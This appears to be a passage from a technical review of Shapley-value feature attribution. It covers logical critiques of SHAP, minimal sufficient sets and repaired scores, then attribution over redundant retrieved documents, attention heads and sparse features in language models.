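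Even perfect estimates would leave too many numbers to read. A model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

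## Minimal sufficient sets and the logical objection to SHAP

One can also explain a prediction by listing the combinations of features that are enough for it, instead of scoring features or pairs of features. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their values in x guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any one feature would end that guarantee. Researchers who explain models with formal logic call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. They also look for contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose values one could change to get a different class.

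For a fire with both smoke and heat, the lists are short:

| Alarm | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal sets that can change the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoke OR heat | {smoke}, {heat} | {smoke, heat} |
| Smoke AND heat | {smoke, heat} | {smoke}, {heat} |

The first row shows that there are two separate routes to the output. A reader can't learn this from the Shapley values, which are 1/2 and 1/2 for both alarms.

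The guarantee has to hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur. If the model returns the first of the two coins that always match, the only minimal sufficient set is {first coin}. If the guarantee only has to hold for combinations found in the data, {second coin} is also a minimal sufficient set.

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Relevance depends on the input being explained. If there is smoke but no heat, {smoke} is the only minimal sufficient set for the OR alarm, so heat is irrelevant, even though heat would trigger the alarm if there were no smoke.

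### A relevant feature with a score of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that irrelevant features should score zero and relevant features should have nonzero scores. They found that SHAP scores violate both requirements, even when computed exactly.

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a counterexample with only two features, each 0 or 1. The input being explained is (1, 1).

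| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1 and something else whenever x₁ = 0. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₁}, and x₂ is irrelevant. (For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues ignore differences up to a threshold. They set it at 0.5, which by their own definition would make 1.5 count as unchanged, so the example needs a slightly lower threshold.)

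The value function is the expected output given the features in the coalition. All four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent and the conditional and interventional versions agree. The expected output is 0.75 with no features, 1 with only x₁, 1.25 with only x₂ and 1 with both.

| Order of joining | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
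| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 0.25 |

The two contributions of x₁ cancel, so the only relevant feature scores zero and the irrelevant one gets all the credit. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) extends this to a family of models. If the outputs for x₁ = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, x₁ scores 0 and the irrelevant feature scores α, which can be arbitrarily large.

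The problem also occurs when the output can only be 0 or 1. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example that works like a monitor that sounds if it is switched on and exactly one of three sensors reads 0. Suppose the monitor is on and all three sensors read 1, so it is silent. The three readings guarantee silence whether the monitor is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. Yet the switch has a Shapley value of 0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 for each reading.

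If all 16 inputs are equally likely, fixing the switch at "on" doubles the chance of an alarm. The chance rises by 3/16 if no readings are in the coalition, by 1/4 if one or two are, and by 0 if all three are. The switch is equally likely to join after zero, one, two or three readings, so its score is the average of these four increases, (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4 = 11/64.

Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. They give a relevant feature a score of zero by making it choose between two copies of the same function, each applied to different features. The smallest case returns x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. At (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so x₁ is relevant. Adding x₁ raises the expected output by 1/4 if only x₂ is present, lowers it by 1/4 if only x₃ is present, and otherwise leaves it unchanged,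 so x₁ has a score of zero.

### How common the conflicts are

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. Each function has 16 possible inputs.

| Conflict | Functions with at least one such input | Share of all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
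| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The rankings ignore the sign of the score. The paper highlights the percentages in the middle column, but the last column is more useful to someone explaining a single prediction.

Conflicts also occur in models that other people built. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined two published decision trees, again treating all inputs as equally likely. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs in a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of 486 in a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. In five models trained on public data sets, this happened for 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested, depending on the model.

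Irrelevant features get nonzero scores so often partly because relevance leaves out evidence against the prediction. For example, if smoke and heat are each present half of the time, and the OR alarm detects smoke but no heat, the absence of heat gets a score of −1/8 because it makes an alarm less likely on average. But it is irrelevant, because it can't help guarantee that the alarm sounds.

In a more practical example, the meningitis tree predicts the disease for a patient over five who lives in a rural area, isn't vomiting and has no petechiae (small bleeds under the skin). The prediction has two minimal sufficient sets, {age, area} and {age, no vomiting}. The absence of petechiae scores −0.14, while the area and the lack of vomiting score only 0.04 each. Petechiae are in neither set, so they are irrelevant by the logical definition, but a doctor would probably want to know that a typical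 sign of the disease is absent.

### Are relevance and influence the same thing?

Huang and Marques-Silva reject the objection that relevance and average influence are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. In their view, a score must be misleading if it is zero for the only feature that matters. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with "no influence" on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, and say that their own examples disprove such claims.

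The examples don't violate the axioms, though. In the two-feature model, x₂ changes the output by 2 whenever x₁ = 0, so it isn't a null player. Its score correctly measures how far x₂ = 1 moves the expected output, averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added.

The critics have a stronger case about how people read the scores. Someone who sees a score of zero for x₁ may conclude that changing x₁ would make no difference, when it is the only way to change the prediction. This could seriously mislead an applicant who wants a different decision.

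Huang and Marques-Silva offer adversarial examples as further support. These are inputs altered to get a different prediction, and the smallest sets of altered features never include an irrelevant one. However, those sets are the contrastive explanations, which together always contain exactly the same features as the minimal sufficient sets. The result therefore restates the definition of relevance and isn't separate evidence.

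The scores also depend on the assumed distribution and the value function, while the sufficient sets don't. If x₂ equals 1 in only a quarter of cases, x₁ scores 0.125 instead of zero and x₂ scores 0.375. With an all-zero baseline, x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 1. The irrelevant feature, x₂, still ranks first in both cases. The critics could also choose other outputs for which x₁ scores zero under a different distribution. Changing the distribution or the baseline therefore doesn't solve the problem in general, and Huang and Marques-Silva report that they found even more conflicts in their first tests with baselines.

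### The critics' own repair

By 2025 the critics had concluded that the fault lay in the value function rather than in Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues propose a value function that is 1 if the coalition is a sufficient set, meaning that fixing its features' values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only when adding it makes a coalition sufficient.

They prove that the new scores are never negative and are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. Renumbering the classes doesn't affect the scores, and the classes don't need to be numbers. In the two-feature example, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the monitor example, each reading gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0.

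The repair doesn't distinguish alternatives from features that are all required. Smoke and heat still get 1/2 each for both alarms. This follows from another of their theorems. The Shapley values stay the same if a coalition counts for 1 when changing its features can change the prediction, instead of when holding them fixed guarantees it. Holding any non-empty set fixed guarantees the OR alarm's output, and changing any non-empty set can change the AND alarm's output, so the two alarms must have the same scores.

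The scores also always add up to 1, however far the prediction is from the average. Evidence against the prediction scores zero, as the missing petechiae would for the meningitis patient.

Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change that works with existing software. They replace the model with one that outputs 1 if the predicted class is the same as for x and 0 otherwise, then run SHAP on it. Across all 112 inputs of six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. But the trees came from the critics' earlier counterexamples, in which the numbers assigned to other classes had distorted the averages. If a model has only the outputs 0 and 1, the change can at most reverse the signs of the exact scores, so the switch in the monitor example would still have the largest score. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge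 that this version offers no guarantee.

### The cost of finding sufficient sets

To find one minimal sufficient set, a program can start with all the features and try to remove each in turn, leaving it out if the rest are still sufficient. This takes only one check per feature, but each check has to show that no input that matches x on the remaining features gets a different class.

Finding a minimal sufficient set is harder for some models than for others. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), a conference talk given in July, reviewed progress up to 2022. By then, programs could find one such set in polynomial time for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. The task was hard in theory but manageable in practice for random forests and boosted trees, and hard in both theory and practice for neural networks.

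Computing the scores requires more than one minimal sufficient set. Létoffé and colleagues prove that their repaired scores are NP-hard to compute even for d-DNNF circuits, a class of logic circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time. The number of minimal sufficient sets can also grow exponentially with the number of features. If an alarm sounds when at least 10 of its 20 sensors are on, and all 20 are on, then any 10 of them form a minimal sufficient set, which gives 184,756 sets.

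In nuSHAP, the tool from the July talk, Marques-Silva and colleagues check sufficiency against a sample of inputs instead of proving it. The tool treats a set of features as sufficient if no input in the sample matches x on those features but gets a different prediction. It then estimates the repaired Shapley values from random orderings of the features. A feature that is irrelevant in the sample always scores exactly zero.

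They compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 data sets, giving both tools the same samples. Their measure of agreement between the rankings puts most weight on the top few features and equals 1 for a perfect match.

| Data set (features) | Mean agreement | SHAP time | nuSHAP time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris (4) | 0.84 | under 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| Corral (6) | 0.53 | 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| Adult income (14) | 0.37 | 3.4 s | 1.9 s |
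| Coil2000 (85) | 0.05 | 28.2 s | 1.7 s |
| MNIST digits (784) | 0.00 | 281.3 s | 48.9 s |

Marques-Silva and colleagues say there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores and conclude that SHAP's rankings are almost always misleading. The first claim is too strong for the iris data. The second doesn't follow from the comparison, because the tools measure different things and there was no independent standard of correctness. The results do show that the choice of tool matters a great deal when there are many features.

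A sample can also make a set look sufficient when it isn't. Suppose the sample is the original data, and no other row shares any of x's values. Each feature then appears sufficient alone, so all features get equal scores, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example of conditional values estimated from sparse data.

The sample also determines how nuSHAP treats duplicates. For the two matching coins and a model that returns the first, each coin gets 1/2 if the sample is real data. If the sample includes mismatched pairs, the first coin gets 1 and the second gets 0. Conditional and interventional SHAP differ in the same way.

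### Sharing credit within each set

Scores can also come directly from the list of minimal sufficient sets. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva suggest ranking features by how often they appear in the list, with more weight on smaller sets. Researchers who study voting power have developed precise rules of this kind:

- The Deegan-Packel index gives every minimal set an equal part of the credit and divides it equally among the set's members.
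- The Holler-Packel index counts the minimal sets that contain each feature, then scales the counts to add up to 1.
- The responsibility index gives a feature 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set that contains it. These scores have no fixed total.

For the model A AND (B OR C), with all three features equal to 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Deegan-Packel splits 1/2 equally within each set, so A gets 1/4 from each set, for a total of 1/2, while B and C get 1/4 each. Holler-Packel counts two sets for A and one each for B and C, which gives the same shares. The table compares these scores with the repaired Shapley values. Each cell lists the features in alphabetical order.

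| Model | Repaired Shapley | Deegan-Packel | Holler-Packel | Responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A OR B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| A AND B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A AND (B OR C) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| A OR (B AND C) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

Only the responsibility index distinguishes OR from AND in the first two rows, which it can do because its scores don't have to add up to 1. But in the third row it gives all three features the same score, even though A is in both minimal sets and B and C are each in only one.

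Deegan-Packel has an advantage when a required feature appears alongside many alternatives. If the model requires A and any one of nine other features, A's Deegan-Packel share stays at 1/2, while its Shapley value rises to 9/10. The share is not stable when A is one of the alternatives. If any one of ten features is enough, A gets only 1/10 under either rule.

### Lipton's beetle

The beetle example that Kumar and colleagues cited against additive explanations also follows the rule A AND (B OR C), where A is the right temperature and B and C are the two mutations. Peter Lipton preferred to cite the temperature because it is necessary, so it belongs to every minimal sufficient set.

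All the scores in the table that add up to 1 also rank the temperature first, but they don't show why. Imagine a different species that grows long wings if it has either the right temperature or both mutations, A OR (B AND C). The Shapley values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but now the temperature is sufficient by itself and not necessary. A reader can't tell the two species apart from these scores, but can from their lists of minimal sets. The example is therefore a good argument against giving additive scores as the whole explanation, but a weak one against using them to rank features.

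Necessity isn't always the best guide either. Suppose 99% of beetles live at the right temperature and each mutation occurs independently in 1% of them. A biologist who wants to know why this beetle has longer wings than most would cite the mutations. Interventional Shapley values also favor the mutations, giving each about 0.49 and the temperature less than 0.01. The minimal sufficient sets and every score in the table stay the same because they don't depend on how common each condition is.

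## Redundant text and components in language models

Most players so far have been columns in a table. For a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the players can be words, sentences or documents in the prompt. They can also be parts of the network, such as attention heads, which carry information from some positions in the text to others, or sparse features. Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features.

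Redundancy is common in text. Reports, for example, often repeat a chart's numbers in a sentence and again in a summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked 154 questions about long documents and found that for 19.5% of them, a required fact also appeared outside the location that the benchmark marks as its source.

### Outputs and removal rules

The game needs a numerical output. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, explain systems that look up documents and add them to a language model's prompt. They first let the model answer with all the documents present. The value of a coalition S is the log-likelihood of that same answer when the prompt contains only the documents in S:

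v(S) = Σ over the answer's tokens of log P(token | question, documents in S, earlier tokens of the answer).

Subtracting the value with no documents makes the empty coalition worth zero. The additivity axiom is about adding two games together, not two sets of documents within one game, so it holds even though this value function isn't additive across documents. Nematov and colleagues say instead that this lack of additivity violates the Shapley axioms. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies the formula to each output token separately, so a document can get a large share of the credit for one token and none for the next.

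One can also generate a new answer from each coalition and have a language model grade it, but the grades can be unstable. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) give an example of two answers with the same meaning whose grades, averaged over ten runs, were 0.3 and 1.0.

Deleting a document is a fairly natural way to remove it, because a prompt with fewer documents is still an ordinary prompt. Words are harder to remove, because deleting one can leave an ungrammatical sentence and replacing it adds a new word with effects of its own. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, uses the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a classifier labels negative. When "brief" replaces "confusing" and "practice" replaces "plot", the probability of a negative label is 0.51. Restoring "plot" lowers it to 0.03, so "plot" contributes −0.48 in this coalition, although Lu's reference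 ranking puts it second among the words that favour the negative label. Much of the difference comes from "practice".

In Lu's example, both random replacements and replacements chosen to fit the remaining words could misrank "plot" and "but". Lu recommends replacement words that carry no information about the label. The reference ranking isn't fully independent evidence, though, because Lu chose it by running quantitative tests on rankings proposed by language researchers.

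### Two documents with the same answer

Suppose two retrieved documents each contain the answer, and v = 1 if either is present and 0 otherwise, as in the OR alarm example. Removing one document leaves v unchanged, so leave-one-out gives each document 0, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2. Adding a third copy lowers each share to 1/3.

The pattern is much the same with log-likelihoods. Suppose the answer has a probability of 1% with no documents, 90% with either of two documents alone, and 95% with both. One document raises the log-likelihood by ln 90 = 4.50, and the pair raises it by ln 95 = 4.55. Leave-one-out gives each document 0.05, and the Shapley value gives each 2.28.

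Whether either document really is enough depends on how they overlap. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four models 1,900 questions about invented events, so that the answers had to come from the documents. Every document they used was sufficient for a stronger model to answer the question. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

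| Documents in the prompt | Exact copies of one document | Documents from different genres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% correct | 2% correct |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 72% | 81% |
| 5 | 72% | 88% |

Paraphrases of one document did no better than exact copies. The rule "v = 1 if either is present" is therefore reasonable for copies and paraphrases, apart from questions the model gets wrong anyway, but not for independently written sources. Two documents from different genres raise accuracy by 79 points, so their Shapley values average about 39 points each. Removing one lowers accuracy by only about 8 points, so leave-one-out misses most of the pair's value even though the documents aren't complete substitutes.

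### Attribution tests on overlapping documents

Nematov and colleagues tested attribution on 100 questions from each of two data sets. Each question came with ten documents, five of them relevant. They computed exact Shapley values from all 1,024 coalitions and compared them with cheaper methods. One was ContextCite, which fits a sparse linear model to the effects of removing random parts of the prompt. They also searched exhaustively for the pair of documents whose joint removal lowered the answer's log-likelihood most. The table shows how much of that pair each method's top two documents contained, on average, for the Natural Questions data set:

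| Method | Coalition values | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 75% | 79% | 79% |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| ContextCite | 100 | 75% | 80% | 82% |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 61% | 57% | 62% |

Kernel SHAP with 32 values did almost as well as the exact calculation. Leave-one-out was clearly worse. It found only 59% to 61% of the top five documents, while picking five at random would find 50%.

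Even exact Shapley values miss part of the pair of documents whose removal lowers the score most, and overlap between documents can cause this. Suppose a document appears twice, one or both copies add 1 to the score, and an unrelated document adds 0.6. The Shapley values are 0.5 for each copy and 0.6 for the unrelated document, so the top two are the unrelated document and one copy. Removing those two lowers the score by 0.6, whereas removing both copies lowers it by 1.

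In a separate test, Nematov and colleagues wrote questions about fictional places and put two near-duplicate documents first among ten. Whichever duplicate came first got more credit, in either order. This doesn't violate symmetry, because documents in different positions aren't interchangeable to the model. The choice of output may also contribute, because the value function measures the probability of the model's exact answer, and in their published example that answer used the wording of whichever duplicate came first.

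They conclude that the scores can't distinguish duplicates from documents that each supply half of the answer. The coalition values can, because the interaction is strongly negative between duplicates but not between the two halves.

Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on real documents, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 128 random removals per question. When the fact appeared only once, the passage containing it had an average rank of 2.7. When there were copies, the marked passage's average rank fell to 13.0, and its score was about a third of the usual score. The copies' combined score was about the same as a single passage's score without copies. ContextCite doesn't compute Shapley values, but it divides credit among copies in a similar way.

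They also masked passages and checked whether four models still answered correctly. Depending on the model, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct when the marked passage was masked but a copy remained elsewhere in the input. Only 20% to 53% stayed correct when every known copy was masked. Each model's figures come from only 25 to 32 questions, which the researchers selected because the copies were easy to locate. Masking shows whether an answer depends on a fact, but neither masking nor equal Shapley shares can show which copy the model used.

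### Dividing payments among sources

Some researchers want to use Shapley values to pay publishers whose work appears in AI-generated answers. Patel and colleagues' method, MaxShapley, uses a value function designed for overlap. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. A coalition's value is the sum, over the points, of its best source's score:

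v(S) = Σ over key points of weight × (highest support score among the sources in S).

Each point is scored as a maximum game, as in Lundberg and Lee's profit story, so a group of sources is worth the highest support score among them. If two sources support a point with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.3. Because Shapley values are additive, the program can sum each source's values over all the points without generating any new answers.

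Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions with six sources each, using GPT-4.1 nano. On one data set, its top sources had an overlap of 0.88 with those that human annotators called relevant, where 1 is perfect. It used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values on regenerated answers. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality, and leave-one-out was less accurate throughout.

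MaxShapley never reruns the model that wrote the answer, so its shares show which sources support the answer, not which ones the model used. It also assumes that a second source adds nothing unless it supports some point better than the first. This assumption is reasonable for exact copies but not for the independently written documents in Ross and colleagues' experiment. Patel and colleagues suggest extending the method to reward corroboration.

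Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, group similar documents, compute Shapley values for the groups and divide each group's value equally among its documents. They tested this on 48 queries about Amazon products, each with eight reviews. For the same amount of computation, their method approximated exact Shapley values more accurately than Kernel SHAP and order sampling did. The average error was more than 150% when paying every review equally and more than 30% when paying by relevance to the query.

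They present grouping as an approximation, but it can change the shares of exact copies, as it does with Owen values. For payments, grouping may be the better rule. If a publisher posts nine copies of an article that competes with one other article, the publisher would get 9/10 of the credit under the ordinary Shapley value and 1/2 with grouping. Under both rules, an author whose article is copied by someone else loses part of their share to the copy.

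### Long prompts

Some methods speed up explanations of long prompts without looking for interactions. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues) reduced the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines Shapley values with nearest-neighbour search to trace single words in an answer, such as names and numbers.

Other methods assume that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) finds them with a sparse Fourier transform, which recovers a few strong components from limited samples. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. It reproduces a model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than scores for single inputs do, but it needs tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) instead fits boosted trees to the outputs for masked prompts, which takes about a tenth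 as many runs.

Sparsity is a good assumption for a fact that appears twice, because the overlap is a single interaction between two passages. A fact that appears ten times produces 1,023 non-zero terms, like the ten alternatives in the earlier example. A tree can represent that rule with ten splits, but learning it requires samples in which all ten copies are missing. If each sentence is left out of a sampled prompt with probability one half, only about one prompt in 1,024 meets that condition. The accuracy gains for SPEX and ProxySPEX measure how well they reproduce outputs in general, so they don't show how well either method detects repeated facts.

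### Heads that compensate for one another

Removing part of a network can change what the other parts do. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied this in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. After text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three known heads help the model produce "Mary". The output here is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name.

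Removing the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated, raising their direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their original activity, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing only one group therefore understates its importance, because the backups compensate for missing main heads but contribute little while the main heads are present.

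Suppose, as a simplified game, that a main head alone gives an output of 2, its backup alone gives 1.8, and both together give 2. Leave-one-out assigns 0.2 to the main head and 0 to the backup. The Shapley values are 1.1 and 0.9, so the backup gets almost half the credit even though it adds nothing in the intact network. These values are a sensible measure of what each head can do, but they are misleading about how the network produced this output.

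Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much a head's effect grows after the main heads are removed. In the simplified game, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 1.8, which is the size of the negative interaction. In GPT-2 small, their score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removals and 67% for the best score based on the intact network. The method requires someone to identify the main heads first. In tests on other behaviours, the score agreed with a separate measure of compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads that the method selected completed a partial account of the network better than random heads did.

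The removal rule also affects these results. Setting a head's output to zero changes a later normalisation step, which rescales the signals from the remaining heads. With the normalisation held fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their measured growth and the ranking improved from 94% to 98%. Some studies replace a head's output with its average instead of zero, as Gong and colleagues did in one of their tests.

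Their main comparison doesn't include Shapley values, and no one appears to have published a test of how Shapley values divide credit between known main and backup heads. Such values would also be hard to interpret, because they measure the effect of adding a head when, on average, half of the other heads are missing, and the network may not work at all in that state. Shapley values for the documents in a prompt don't have this problem, because a prompt with half of its documents is still an ordinary prompt.

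### Shapley values for heads and sparse features

Researchers have used Shapley values to choose which attention heads to remove. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) averages each head's SHAP values over code-completion tasks, sets the selected heads to zero and counts the change in correct completions. This test measures the effect of removing those heads, but it doesn't show whether the scores divided credit correctly among redundant heads. ProxySPEX also scores heads, and Butler could remove more of them using its interactions between heads than using single-head scores.

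*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama for removal. Its output is the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, which measures their variety, not the quality of the model's text. It also approximates the Shapley value by using only single heads and pairs:

φᵢ = (entropy of head i) + ½ × Σ over other heads j of (interaction of i and j).

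This approximation fails for groups of three or more copies. If several heads always have the same pattern, with entropy H, the interaction between any two is −H. Two copies get H/2 each, which is correct. Three copies get zero each instead of H/3, and four get −H/2 each instead of H/4. A program that removes the lowest-scoring heads could therefore remove every copy.

Sparse features can also overlap. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts two features as redundant if they affect the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction. In standard autoencoders, 26.1% of the ten most dominant features belonged to such a pair. But the paired features tended to respond to different inputs. For example, several features might represent colour, each in a different context. Features that are rarely active together can't be alternatives for most inputs, so similar directions alone don't show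 how Shapley values would divide the credit.

*MinShap* proposes using its minimum-contribution score to find sparse features, attention heads or larger circuits that a network can do without. For sparse features, a program would set those outside the coalition to zero, convert the rest back into the network's activations, and average the model's output over many inputs. For attention heads, it would set the outputs of those outside the coalition to zero.

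The score again relies on null monotonicity, the condition that a component that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. MinShap derives it from two structural assumptions:

- A component adds nothing to the output only if restoring it leaves the internal representation unchanged.
- If restoring a component leaves the representation unchanged in one coalition, it also does so in every larger one.

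The second assumption always holds for sparse features with the usual linear decoder, because restoring a feature adds the same vector regardless of which other features are present. The first assumption is then too strong to be useful, because it implies that every feature that is ever active affects the output in every coalition. Only features that never activate would be dispensable. Null monotonicity probably holds only approximately for sparse features, according to MinShap, and if so, the exact guarantee no longer applies.

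Heads can violate null monotonicity because later heads use the results of earlier ones. A late head that only passes on an early head's result adds nothing by itself but may be essential once the early head is present. The minimum would mark it as dispensable. The score also assumes that no contribution is negative, which is false for a head that lowers the output.

According to MinShap, redundancy and reorganisation after a removal could break the condition. A main attention head and its backup don't break it by themselves, but if the backup fully compensates for losing the main head, both score zero even though removing both destroys the behaviour. The condition fails if a third component can switch off the main head, because the backup adds nothing alongside the main head alone but becomes useful once the third component is added. MinShap's experiments use ordinary data features, so its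 use on attention heads and sparse features is untested.
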